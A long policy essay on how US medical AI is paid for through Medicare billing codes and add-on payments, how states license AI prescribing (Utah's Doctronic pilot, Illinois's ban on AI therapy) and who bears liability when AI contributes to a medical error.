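| Temporary code first? | No | Yes, 2021 to 2025 |
| Permanent code | 92229, from 2021 | 75577, from 2026 |
| Who signs the report | Nobody, the software issues it | A physician or other qualified professional |
| Medicare's price | Roughly $45 in a doctor's office | About $950 in a hospital outpatient department |

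Use of HeartFlow's plaque product has grown quickly. *What Heartflow (HTFL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Wallace, 2026) reports that close to 500 customer accounts had the product at the start of 2026, and that the company expected about 1,300 by the end of the year. U.S. revenue from the product was $11.8 million in the third quarter. Insurers covering about 82% of Americans now pay for it, up from 78% a quarter earlier.

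Hospitals can try plaque analysis at little financial risk because they already own the scanner and HeartFlow does the analysis. HeartFlow's total revenue of $72.9 million for the quarter, divided by 98,155 paid cases, is about $743 a case. That average mixes two products and several countries, so it is only a rough guide to the price of a plaque analysis. But with no camera to pay off, a hospital that paid $743 and received $950 would be about $200 ahead on the first patient, before staff costs.

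HeartFlow also has some evidence that patients benefit. It compared more than 6,000 patients in its DECIDE registry, matching those whose doctors used plaque analysis with similar patients who had only the CT scan. After a year, the first group had 34% fewer major cardiovascular events and half the rate of heart attacks. By 90 days, half of the first group had reached their target for LDL cholesterol, against 35% of the others.

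The cholesterol result is believable, because a doctor who sees a measurement of plaque has a reason to prescribe more. The 34% gap is harder to accept. Cholesterol drugs prevent fewer heart attacks in the first year than in later ones, so a gap that large after one year is probably partly due to differences between the groups that matching didn't remove. For example, doctors who order an extra analysis may be more attentive. A randomised trial would test this, and it is best run before the service becomes routine.

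### Add-on payments for hospital stays

Neither of these fees applies to most patients admitted to hospital. Medicare pays a fixed sum for an inpatient stay, based mainly on the diagnosis and treatment, and the hospital buys whatever the patient needs out of that sum. A hospital that adopts expensive new technology therefore loses money until Medicare recalculates the payment, which takes years.

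Medicare's new technology add-on payment is meant to cover the gap between its fixed payment to hospitals and the cost of using a product. To qualify, the product must be new, must offer a substantial clinical improvement over what hospitals already have, and must be used in cases that the fixed payment is too low to cover. Medicare then pays up to 65% of the product's cost on top of the fixed payment, for two or three years.

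The first AI software to receive the add-on payment was Viz.ai's ContaCT, in the fiscal year that began in October 2020. ContaCT checks CT scans of the brain's arteries for a blockage in a large vessel when a patient has a suspected stroke. If it suspects one, it sends an alert and the images to a specialist's phone while the usual reading goes on. The company's evidence was mainly that specialists heard about patients sooner, and CMS accepted that as an improvement because brain tissue dies quickly without blood. The maximum payment was $1,040 per case, 65% of the estimated $1,600 cost.

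That estimate was awkward because hospitals paid for ContaCT by subscription, so the cost per patient depended on how many patients each hospital treated. A hospital that paid $25,000 a year and collected the maximum payment for each of 25 patients would receive $26,000 and roughly break even. With 100 patients, it would receive $104,000 for the same software. CMS reduces this problem by basing each payment on the hospital's own charges, but hospitals have some freedom in setting those charges.

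More recent products have followed ContaCT. In August 2026 Aidoc announced an add-on payment for software that checks body CT scans for many urgent conditions and flags the patients who need attention first, according to Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026).

For several years, products with an FDA breakthrough designation could get the add-on without showing a substantial clinical improvement. Medicare was thus paying extra because of a designation that the FDA gives to promising products. Requiring these products to show improvement would delay the money for some of them. But hospitals can still buy a product without the add-on, and asking for evidence before paying extra is reasonable despite the delay, particularly after CAD. The delay would mainly hurt small companies that rely on the money to fund the studies CMS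 wants.

### What insurance claims show

In a 2023 study in NEJM AI, Kevin Wu, James Zou and colleagues searched 11 billion American insurance claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for billing codes specific to AI, which covered 16 procedures. Only two procedures had more than 10,000 claims. Analysis of coronary artery disease, mostly FFRCT, had about 67,000, and diabetic eye screening had about 15,000. Together they made up fewer than 8 claims per million.

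The eye-screening code had existed for 29 months by then, so 15,000 claims is about 6,200 a year. Even if the database held only a quarter of the country's claims, the national total would be about 25,000 a year, or one screening for every 1,200 of the roughly 30 million Americans with diagnosed diabetes. Use was also concentrated in richer areas, in cities and near academic medical centres, although the software should be most useful in places where eye doctors are harder to find.

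Wu and colleagues' figures show that clinics rarely billed for AI, but not how often they used it. The FDA had authorised more than 500 AI devices by then, and most had no billing code of their own. If a hospital runs triage software on every head scan and pays for it from its own budget, that use does not appear in the claims. The data also stop in mid-2023, before FFRCT had a permanent code and before the use of plaque analysis grew rapidly. The figures are good evidence that very few products were paid for separately, but weak evidence of how widely clinics used AI.

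### Does AI go unused because nobody pays for it?

Vendors often say that payment drives adoption, and sales of heart products support this. The FDA cleared HeartFlow's plaque software in 2022, but the company expects most of its accounts at the end of 2026 to have joined in the first year of the permanent code. HeartFlow expanded its sales effort over the same period, so the fee probably explains much of the growth but not all of it, as with CAD.

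AI eye screening had a permanent billing code from 2021 and a national price from 2022, but hardly anyone billed for it. One possible reason is that the $45 fee was too low, and break-even figures support this for small practices. A billing code is therefore not enough if the fee doesn't exceed the clinic's costs. Even when the fee is high enough, a primary care clinic has to find room for a camera, train someone to use it, fit the exam into a short visit and arrange appointments for the people who fail it.

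Some AI has also spread without insurers paying a separate fee for it. Hundreds of hospitals switched on Epic's sepsis model, which came with the records system they already had. Doctors have taken up AI scribes because the software saves them typing. Neither product needed an insurer's approval, and neither had been shown to improve patients' health.

AI that insurers don't pay for separately gets used when the buyer benefits, either because it saves time or because it is nearly free. It is adopted less often when the hospital pays and someone else benefits. If software finds early heart disease and prevents a heart attack eight years later, the patient benefits, and so does whichever insurer covers them then, but the hospital pays for the software without benefiting. Separate payment matters most for tools like this and much less for tools that speed up the hospital's own work, though vendors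 of both kinds complain about not having it.

### Does a fee per use reward use for its own sake?

The fee for CAD was the same whether or not the marks helped, and clinics went on collecting it for ten years after the first large study found no gain. Any fee for each use has this weakness, but software makes it worse. Surgeons have to work more hours to bill for more operations, while a hospital can run a program on twice as many scans with almost no extra work, so only coverage rules limit how much it uses the program.

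In July 2026, CMS raised concerns about vendors that charge hospitals "per click". Discoveries in Health Policy's *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026) explains that such a charge could be a genuine cost, a royalty or an incentive to use the software more, depending on the contract. If a hospital pays the vendor $743 per analysis and Medicare pays the hospital $950, both the vendor and the hospital earn more from each additional analysis.

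Other controls limit use, but mainly at the start. A doctor has to order the analysis, an insurer covers it only for certain patients, and the AMA wants published evidence before it grants a permanent code. These limits are stricter than those on CAD, because Congress wrote the CAD fee into law. But once a service has a permanent code and broad coverage, nobody routinely checks whether patients are better off. HeartFlow told investors that plaque analysis suits about 60% of coronary CT scans, compared with roughly a third for FFRCT. If use grows to that level and a later trial finds only a small benefit, insurers will be trying to cut a fee that many hospitals depend on.

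Paying nothing favours tools that save labour over tools that improve health. It is better to keep paying the fee until a set end date and collect evidence in the meantime.

### The circle, and ways out of it

The AMA says temporary codes exist to solve a circular problem raised by critics, in which a permanent code requires wide use and wide use requires payment. Temporary codes let hospitals record a new service, and those records help show that doctors are using it.

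This has worked for some products. FFRCT moved from a temporary code to a permanent one after about six years, and plaque analysis did so after about five. But in both cases Medicare was already paying hospitals under the temporary code, and HeartFlow could afford to wait and run large studies in the meantime. If no insurer pays on a temporary code, the code only identifies the product, and a small company may run out of money before the code's five years are up. The AMA's reply is therefore only half right, because early payment is the way out of the circle and the code only makes that payment possible.

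One alternative is bundling, which Medicare eventually adopted for CAD. It removes the reward for pointless use and lets a radiology department that reads faster with AI keep the savings. But a hospital paid the same amount either way has no financial reason to buy software that finds more disease without saving time. CMS considered bundling more clinical software in its outpatient proposal for 2027 but held back because patients might have lost access.

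Medicare is testing payment for outcomes in chronic disease care through a programme called ACCESS, which makes regular payments to organisations that use technology to manage patients. The organisations get the full amount only if patients reach measurable health goals, and they earn nothing extra by running their software more often.

Paying for results only works where a result appears soon and is easy to measure. Blood pressure qualifies, but finding a cancer early may not change anything measurable for years. Even with blood pressure, people tend to enrol when a reading is unusually high, and many would have a lower reading next time without treatment. If 100 patients join with high blood pressure and 30 would have improved anyway, a programme without a comparison group pays the company for those 30.

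### Medicare's rules for 2027

CMS published the final physician fee schedule in November 2026, which lowers the conversion factor from January 1. The bigger changes for software are in the July 2026 outpatient proposal, and the details below are as proposed. Becker's Payer Issues' *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software* describes the proposal as the agency's first attempt at a standard payment structure for programs that turn patient data into a diagnosis, a risk score or a treatment recommendation. CMS would call these programs "Software as a Medical Service".

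The category would start with 36 codes, including those for automated retinal imaging and FFRCT. CMS would move 21 of them into the new-technology price bands at about their 2026 rates. Codes that it already bundles in some circumstances would not change. Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service* stresses that the arrangement is temporary, and CMS has promised a fuller plan later. CMS also wants to stop treating algorithm-only tests as laboratory tests. McDermott+'s *CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule (PFS) proposed rule takeaways* lists the matching change for doctors' offices.

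Under the proposal, a hospital that runs several programs on the same patient would collect the full rate for each. CMS asked whether it should discount the additional programs, as it does for some surgery, where it pays half price for every procedure after the most expensive. For three programs at $950 each, the hospital would receive $2,850 without the discount and $1,900 with it. This could matter more than CMS's other questions because, as companies sell more programs that work from a single scan, the answer will determine how much hospitals gain by adding another.

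CMS followed this in November with a roadmap for clinical AI, according to Bettelheim and Owens (2026) in *DEA telemedicine rule settles prescribing flap*. They describe the roadmap as part of the administration's most concrete steps yet towards having insurance cover AI as care in its own right, but note that it does not settle who would be liable for mistakes or who would be paid.

The AMA has kept adding codes, including 299 in its 2027 set, 10 of them for AI, according to Twenter's *AMA releases CPT 2027 code set with 299 new codes* (2026). But CMS is questioning whether to keep relying on the AMA. Its July proposal for doctors' fees asked for public comment on the CPT system and the RUC, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *CMS Releases Physician Fee Schedule Rule* (2026). The proposal also replaced several CPT codes with CMS's own, a possible sign that the agency may move away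 from the AMA's process, according to the Endocrine Society's *CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule Summary*.

The case for change is fairly strong for AI. The RUC's members are experts in how long a procedure takes a doctor and how hard it is, but that expertise is of little use in valuing a program that takes seconds. They also represent specialties whose income depends on the values they recommend. If CMS built its own system, it could price software by its results. But clinics could then have to bill the same service under two codes, one for Medicare and one for private insurers, as mammography clinics did in 2017.

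## Medical licences and AI that acts without a doctor

Medicare has set a price for eye screening that no doctor reviews, but state law determines whether software has the right to act alone. Every American state reserves the practice of medicine for people with a licence, and most define it broadly as diagnosing or treating a disease, prescribing for it, or offering to do any of these. The range of work that each type of licence allows is called its scope of practice. A physician's licence covers nearly all of medicine, while a pharmacist's covers dispensing drugs and a shorter list of tasks that varies between states.

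### Products and practitioners

The FDA regulates medical products, while the states regulate the people who practise medicine. The FDA decides what a company may sell a device for, but a doctor may legally use it for another purpose. If the doctor does so carelessly, the state medical board can discipline them but can't take the device off the market. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that states regulate health care partly through "our scope of practice and our professional practice laws".

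FDA authorisation doesn't make a program a practitioner. LumineticsCore, the autonomous eye-screening system, is a prescription device, so its maker may sell it only to licensed practitioners or on their order. A clinician orders the exam, the software issues a result that nobody checks, and a clinician decides what to do about it.

Software that prescribes has a bigger problem, because the law reserves prescribing for licensed people. Federal law lets a pharmacist dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed to prescribe it. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note by the law firm Dinsmore on Utah's experiment with AI prescription renewals, treats the software's making clinical judgements and prescribing as the main legal concern. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs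 to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

### How Utah sets its own rules aside

Utah's legislature created Boyd's office in 2024 through the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act. The office can sign an agreement, known as a regulatory sandbox, that relaxes or suspends a state rule for one company's product while the state monitors the results. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agency in charge of the field must also sign, which for medicine is the Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement lasts up to 12 months and the office can extend it twice, so a pilot can run for up to three years. The office can't waive federal law.

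The first agreement on prescriptions, signed in October 2025, was with Doctronic, which runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced it on January 6. The agreement covers renewals of about 190 common drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed. The AI may not start a patient on a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list included a headache pill containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence, because federal regulations exempt that combination from controlled-substance rules. The office has since removed it.

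The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the waivers. The licensing division agreed not to treat the AI's prescription renewals as unlicensed practice. It also agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on those renewals, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. This is hard to reconcile with the office's FAQ, which says that a licensed professional is responsible for patients' care and that the licensing standards for that professional are "untouched".

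Doctronic's main evidence before launch was its own study of 500 urgent-care video visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans agreed in 99.2%. That is good evidence about urgent care, but deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug for another 90 days is a different task.

### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

A patient who wants a renewal creates an account, proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The software matches the name and dose, then checks Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy dispensing records, for a more recent prescription. It asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses. If everything fits the guidelines, it approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. If not, it passes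 the case to a doctor. A renewal costs $4, according to Dinsmore.

The agreement reduces human review in three phases. In phase one, a Utah-licensed physician checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and a physician reviews every one afterwards. In phase three, physicians review a sample of 5–10% of renewals each month.

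Phase one originally covered the first 250 patients. The office has since changed the rule so that each group of drugs stays in phase one until the AI has processed 250 prescriptions in that group, and the office must still approve the move to phase two. If the groups match the nine or so classes in the published drug list, doctors will check about 2,250 renewals in advance. This is an improvement, because doctors would learn little about how the AI handles blood thinners from 250 renewals made up mostly of allergy pills and statins.

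The change from phase one to phase two matters more than the change from phase two to phase three. In phase two, a doctor who reviews a renewal after the patient has collected the pills can correct a mistake, but the patient may already have taken several doses. By phase three, at least nine in ten renewals go unchecked. In the terms used for other medical AI, Doctronic's system is assistive in phase one and autonomous from phase two, although the software and the drug list may be identical.

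### The medical board's letter and the state's reply

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The state didn't dispute this, but replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the agreement included many of their suggestions. It also said that the board only advises the licensing division and should have approved its letter in a public meeting. The state was probably within its powers, but leaving out the board was a mistake, because the state could have had its advice on certain drugs before launch. In May the office proposed removing flecainide,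 a drug for irregular heartbeats, and tightening the rules for blood thinners, steroids and one diuretic, after members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about such drugs.

The board's main medical argument was that each refill requires a new clinical decision, because the dose may need changing or a new drug may interact with the old one. The state answered that the AI asks about all of this and sends complicated cases to a doctor. But the AI relies heavily on what patients tell it. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he often finds a patient's history has changed after six months, and that "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now."

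Dispensing records show which drugs a patient collected, but not a recent kidney test or a note that a specialist wanted to stop one of them. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argued that ordinary renewals aren't much better informed. Covering doctors approve refills from a queue, often with little review, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill, typically of 30 days, without the prescriber's permission. The office conceded that this defence is incomplete, because a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and up-to-date records matter most in long-term illness.

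The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or hold a video visit first, but chose to have the company recommend these steps and record why patients decline. One reason was that about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict rule would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. Another was that the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. This second reason is weak because the list includes levothyroxine, whose dose doctors adjust using thyroid blood tests, and furosemide, which can disturb a patient's potassium levels and kidney function.

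The board also warned that patients could remain on outdated treatment for months or years. The state replied that patients must see a clinician at regular intervals. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law and policy, points out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that doctors use expiring prescriptions as a reason to bring patients in, and that those visits are also a chance for preventive care. A patient who can renew for $4 may skip the visit. The limit on refills reduces this risk, but only if it is about as strict as the patient's own doctor would have been.

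The board wrote that the state must not let "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety. The state correctly answered that it has no financial interest in the result, but Doctronic does. The company earns money from renewals and hopes to sell them in other states, so it benefits when the AI approves more of them.

The state's best argument against a suspension was that it would protect nobody, since a licensed physician was checking every renewal. That was a good reason to continue phase one, but not to start phase two, which replaces continuous review with occasional review. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected to this change in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026).

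### The first five months

In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months of Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* report the percentages.

| Per 1,000 requests | Cases |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
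| First physician agreed with the renewal | about 655 |
| First physician wanted more information | about 65 |
| Neither physician found the renewal appropriate | about 22 |
| AI sent the case to a physician | 280 |
| Physician agreed that this was necessary | about 193 |
| Physician thought the AI was too cautious | about 87 |

The results suggest that the AI tends to be cautious, which the state welcomed. But Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the AI's decisions, and the method was likely to overstate its performance. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. A second physician then reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The rate rose to 97% because the state counted a renewal as appropriate if either physician accepted it. A fairer test would also have sent a sample of the approved renewals to a second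 physician, without telling that physician what the first had decided.

The reviewers also relied on the information that the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a bleeding ulcer, the AI and both physicians could agree on a dangerous renewal. Smith raised the same concern, according to board minutes on the State of Utah website. Checking a sample of renewals against the patients' full records would reveal such errors.

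After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. It also said that outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system had found potential weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Even a perfect record in a small pilot leaves a lot of uncertainty. If physicians check 250 renewals and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%. If they check 1,250 and find none, the upper limit falls to about 0.24%, or 240 serious errors per 100,000 renewals. Ordinary refills also go wrong, but the pilot has no comparison group to show how often.

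The benefits are uncertain too. The office and the company both cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Many of them stop because of cost or side effects, or forget, and easier renewals do little for these patients. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

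Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one about seven months after its launch. By then the state had also started an independent review, which Mello had criticised it for not planning. The pilot's original term ended in October 2026, and neither the state nor Doctronic appears to have announced an extension, a move to phase two, or the review's findings. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots on October 9.

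### Psychiatric renewals and new acne prescriptions

Utah has signed more agreements since, and some set clearer standards. Legion Health's AI renews prescriptions for non-controlled psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the AI's recommendations to match a physician's in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's published agreement lists physician agreement as a benchmark but sets no minimum. If the state had held Doctronic to Legion's first standard and measured agreement the same way, neither 91% nor 97% would have met it.

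Nolla Health's pilot, which opened in October 2026, goes further than renewals. Its AI diagnoses acne and prescribes treatment for patients who may never have seen a doctor about it. The office limits it to mild and moderate acne and to creams and gels such as tretinoin. The system must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. According to the office's FAQ, two independent physicians must approve every prescription at first. The company can ask for lighter review once, across hundreds of patients, the AI has agreed with the physicians at least 95% of the time and missed none of the cases it should have refused.

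In these cases, a renewal may be riskier than a new prescription. An adult who gets the wrong acne cream will probably lose a few months and have some irritated skin, but a patient who renews a blood thinner despite a new ulcer could bleed to death. Regulators should therefore decide how much review a tool needs mainly by how much harm a wrong answer could do and how easily a doctor could reverse that harm. The safest design is also less useful, because it excludes minors, the age group in which acne is most common.

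### Illinois bans AI therapy

Illinois made nearly the opposite choice for mental health. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy. They may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. They must review any treatment plan AI drafts. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

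The ban prevents a company from selling a chatbot as a therapist before anyone knows whether it helps people or how it responds to a suicidal user. But it leaves a large gap, because it exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. In practice, it probably can't stop someone from discussing their depression with a general chatbot every night. As with the FDA's rules on devices, much depends on what the maker claims, so the ban could keep out a tested therapy chatbot while leaving general ones available.

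In a randomised trial that Dartmouth researchers published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, adults who used a specialised therapy chatbot called Therabot for four weeks had greater improvement in depression symptoms than people on a waiting list. But the researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, which a company selling a chatbot might not do. The trial is a good reason to allow supervised studies, but not to let companies sell therapy chatbots without conditions.

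Utah regulates mental health chatbots instead of banning them. A 2025 law limits what they can do with personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI. This approach carries more risk for patients in the short run than a ban would, but it lets companies legally offer a tested product. Illinois would need to change its law to allow one.

### Should a state license software?

Utah's waivers are temporary, so the state will have to choose a permanent rule. *Healthcare AI*, a state presentation to the medical board, lists four options, one of which is a form of physician licence for AI. Under that option, the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce the rules afterwards. Under another option, collaborative practice, the AI would work under a physician's oversight. The state also asked the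 board to help assess about 40 new pilot proposals, which is a lot of work for a process that reviews each product by hand.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, also argues for licensing. According to TechTarget, he says AI tools increasingly work like clinicians and so need a common standard of readiness. He argues that medicine adopted standards for doctors to protect patients from uneven training and unproven practitioners.

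The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI count as a prescriber under federal drug law if a state authorised it and the FDA cleared or approved it. The bill had not become law by July 2026, when the Associated Press said federal law still barred AI from handling prescriptions.

To get a licence, doctors must first show competence by passing national exams and then working for years under supervision. Software can meet this requirement well, and in some ways better than people, since a state can test it on 100,000 cases before it treats anyone. But exams work for people partly because doctors who have one skill tend to have related ones. A doctor who manages diabetes well will probably notice that a patient is confused or has been drinking. A program's success with prescription renewals is weaker evidence of other skills, so its licence would have to list the tasks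 it covers.

A licence also assumes that the person who passed the test is the person who treats the patient, but software can change overnight. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it was too cautious. That may be a sensible improvement, but the agreement rates from phase one would not measure how the tuned version performs. Mello calls a similar risk "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes after the first approval and those changes get much less scrutiny. A state could address this by licensing a specific version and requiring new tests after a major update, much like the FDA's change control plans.

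Licensing also lets a medical board discipline doctors by putting them on probation, requiring supervision, or suspending or revoking their licences. The Utah minutes that record Smith's concern also describe an interview with a licensee on probation, who had returned to work and brought a supervisor to the meeting. A state can supervise or suspend software at least as easily, and one order can stop every copy. The order would need to reach every copy because a faulty update can harm everyone who uses the program that day, whereas a careless doctor harms only their own patients.

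The threat of losing a licence can deter a doctor, who would lose the benefit of years of training and most of their income, and couldn't start again under another name. Software can't be deterred this way, so any licence for AI has to put the penalty on a company or a person. The threat may be weaker for a large company, because one product may be a small part of its revenue and it can apply again with a new one.

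Utah puts a physician's name and licence on every AI prescription. The Doctronic agreement weakens this safeguard, because the licensing division has agreed not to discipline the physician just for lending the name. The remaining deterrents are that the state could end the pilot or an injured patient could sue. Utah's AI office now requires companies to carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves.

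Medical boards would also not be well suited to judging AI. They know how refills go wrong, as the changes to Doctronic's drug list showed, but few of their members know how to test software. Eight of the 11 signatories of Utah's letter were physicians and the other three were physician assistants, so all belong to professions that AI could partly replace. Their objections were mostly sound, and the American College of Physicians also wrote to the board's chair that AI should complement clinicians' judgement, not replace it. Still, a board with the sole power to license AI could protect its members' work while believing it was protecting patients. Splitting the job between the FDA and the states, as the Healthy Technology Act would, reduces that problem, but companies would have to satisfy the FDA and potentially all fifty states.

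A permit for one version of one product would keep most of what is useful in a licence without suggesting that software has a doctor's general competence. The state could require the maker to post a large bond and make the physician who signs fully subject to discipline again. It would also have to limit how many prescriptions go out under one physician's name. A physician who did nothing but sign 100,000 renewals a year would have about 70 seconds for each.

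## Who pays when AI contributes to a medical error

Utah agreed not to treat Doctronic's prescription renewals as unlicensed practice, but a patient harmed by a renewal can still sue. Lawsuits over medical AI mostly rely on medical malpractice law, which covers careless treatment, and product liability law, which covers defective goods. AI doesn't fit neatly into either, because a program that suggests a diagnosis is a product that does part of a doctor's work.

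### Malpractice and product liability

To win a malpractice case, a patient has to prove duty, breach, causation and harm. The doctor must have owed the patient a duty of care, which normally begins when the doctor takes on the case. The doctor must have breached that duty by falling below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonable professional would have done. The breach must have caused the patient real harm. Many claims that look strong fail because the patient cannot prove causation. If one radiologist misses a tumour in January and another finds it in June, the patient has to show that treatment in January would probably have gone better.

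Courts traditionally judged the standard of care by custom, or what other doctors normally do, as Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer explain in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Courts in some states now ask what a reasonable physician would have done, even if most physicians do something else. A custom takes years to form, so under the newer test a jury could find much sooner that ignoring a good AI tool was unreasonable.

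Product liability depends more on the product than on the conduct of the person using it. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for the harm a defective product causes even if the company was careful. The defect can be in the manufacturing, the design or the warnings. Every copy of a program is the same, so claims about AI will mostly concern design and warnings. Many states use a risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, according to Jamie Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith who writes for manufacturers' defence lawyers. Most states also require the patient to show that a safer design was available, according to Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024). For a program that reads scans, the safer design might be a version trained on more images from older scanners. The patient would need the company's own records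 to prove that such a version was available.

| Defendant | Usual claim | Example | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Malpractice | Dismisses a correct AI warning without looking at the scan again | Other careful doctors would have read the scan the same way |
| Hospital | Negligence, its own or its employees' | Sets the threshold of a sepsis alert so high that it misses most cases | The doctor made the decision and was not an employee |
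| Developer | Product liability, negligence or fraud | Sells a program that fails on one make of scanner and doesn't warn anyone | Software is not a product, or the doctor had the final say |

The doctor or hospital usually faces the claim. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, said that health care providers are the liable party in most states (Tanner, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, 2026).

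A patient can use strict liability only if the court accepts that software is a product. Otherwise, the patient has to prove that the developer was careless. Courts have been reluctant to treat software as a product because it is intangible and companies usually license it instead of selling it. Lanphear thinks this reluctance is fading, mainly in cases outside medicine. In 2023 a federal court in California compared individual features of social media apps, such as parental controls, to physical products and let design claims proceed. In 2024 a Florida court treated the entire Grindr dating app as a product because its maker had designed it, marketed it widely and profited from it. In 2025 another Florida judge let product claims proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbot a 14-year-old boy had used heavily before he killed himself.

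### Following or overriding the AI

Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department with stroke symptoms. The doctor wants to give a clot-dissolving drug, which would be disastrous if the patient's brain is bleeding. An AI program checks the CT scan for a bleed, and a radiologist then decides whether to follow or override its result, which may be right or wrong.

| | While AI is still unusual | Once careful doctors normally use it |
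|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor follows | Normally no injury and no claim | The same |
| AI right, doctor overrides | The doctor is liable if a careful radiologist working alone would have seen the bleed | The doctor probably also has to show a good reason for dismissing the warning |
| AI wrong, doctor follows | Relying on the program is a weak excuse | Reliance is a better defence, unless the error was obvious |
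| AI wrong, doctor overrides | Normally no injury and no claim | The same |

Courts see only the cases in which the final decision was wrong, because a doctor who correctly overrules a faulty program prevents an injury. Over a year, a radiologist might dismiss 100 false warnings and one true one, and only dismissing the true one could lead to a lawsuit.

The table is easiest to apply to a diagnosis that is either right or wrong. Treatment is harder, because a good decision can still end badly. If a program correctly recommends an unusual dose and the patient has a rare reaction, the doctor may have to defend departing from custom. The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in 2019 that this legal risk would discourage doctors from taking personalised advice from AI. While custom sets the standard, doctors are safest using a program to confirm what they already planned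 to do, though this helps patients least.

Once AI use is common, doctors who don't use it may risk malpractice liability. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) predicts that the standard of care may come to include AI. Courts can also find doctors liable for following their profession's custom. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), eye doctors had followed the custom of not testing patients under 40 for glaucoma, and a young woman lost much of her sight. The Washington Supreme Court held them liable because the test was cheap, harmless and reliable. Few courts have followed that decision, but patients could make the same argument about a cheap and accurate AI check.

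It isn't obvious when AI use becomes normal. More than 80% of physicians in a newer AMA survey use AI at work, but the average physician has only 2.3 uses for it, including writing notes (Pennic, 2026, *AMA Survey*). A court would ask whether AI use is normal for the particular task, such as reading head scans for bleeding. Custom can also protect a poor tool, as it may have done for CAD.

### How FDA approval can block a lawsuit

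A patient who sues a device maker may lose before the court considers whether the device was defective, because federal law can override state law, a principle called pre-emption. State law mostly governs malpractice and product liability, but the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. Two Supreme Court cases, both suits against the manufacturer Medtronic, determine how far this bar extends.

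In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let Lora Lohr sue over a pacemaker that had failed and left her needing emergency surgery. The pacemaker had reached the market through the 510(k) route. The Court reasoned that the FDA had compared the pacemaker with an older device and had not required any particular design, so a jury that found the design unsafe would not contradict a specific federal requirement. At the time, the FDA spent about 20 hours on an average 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 hours for premarket approval.

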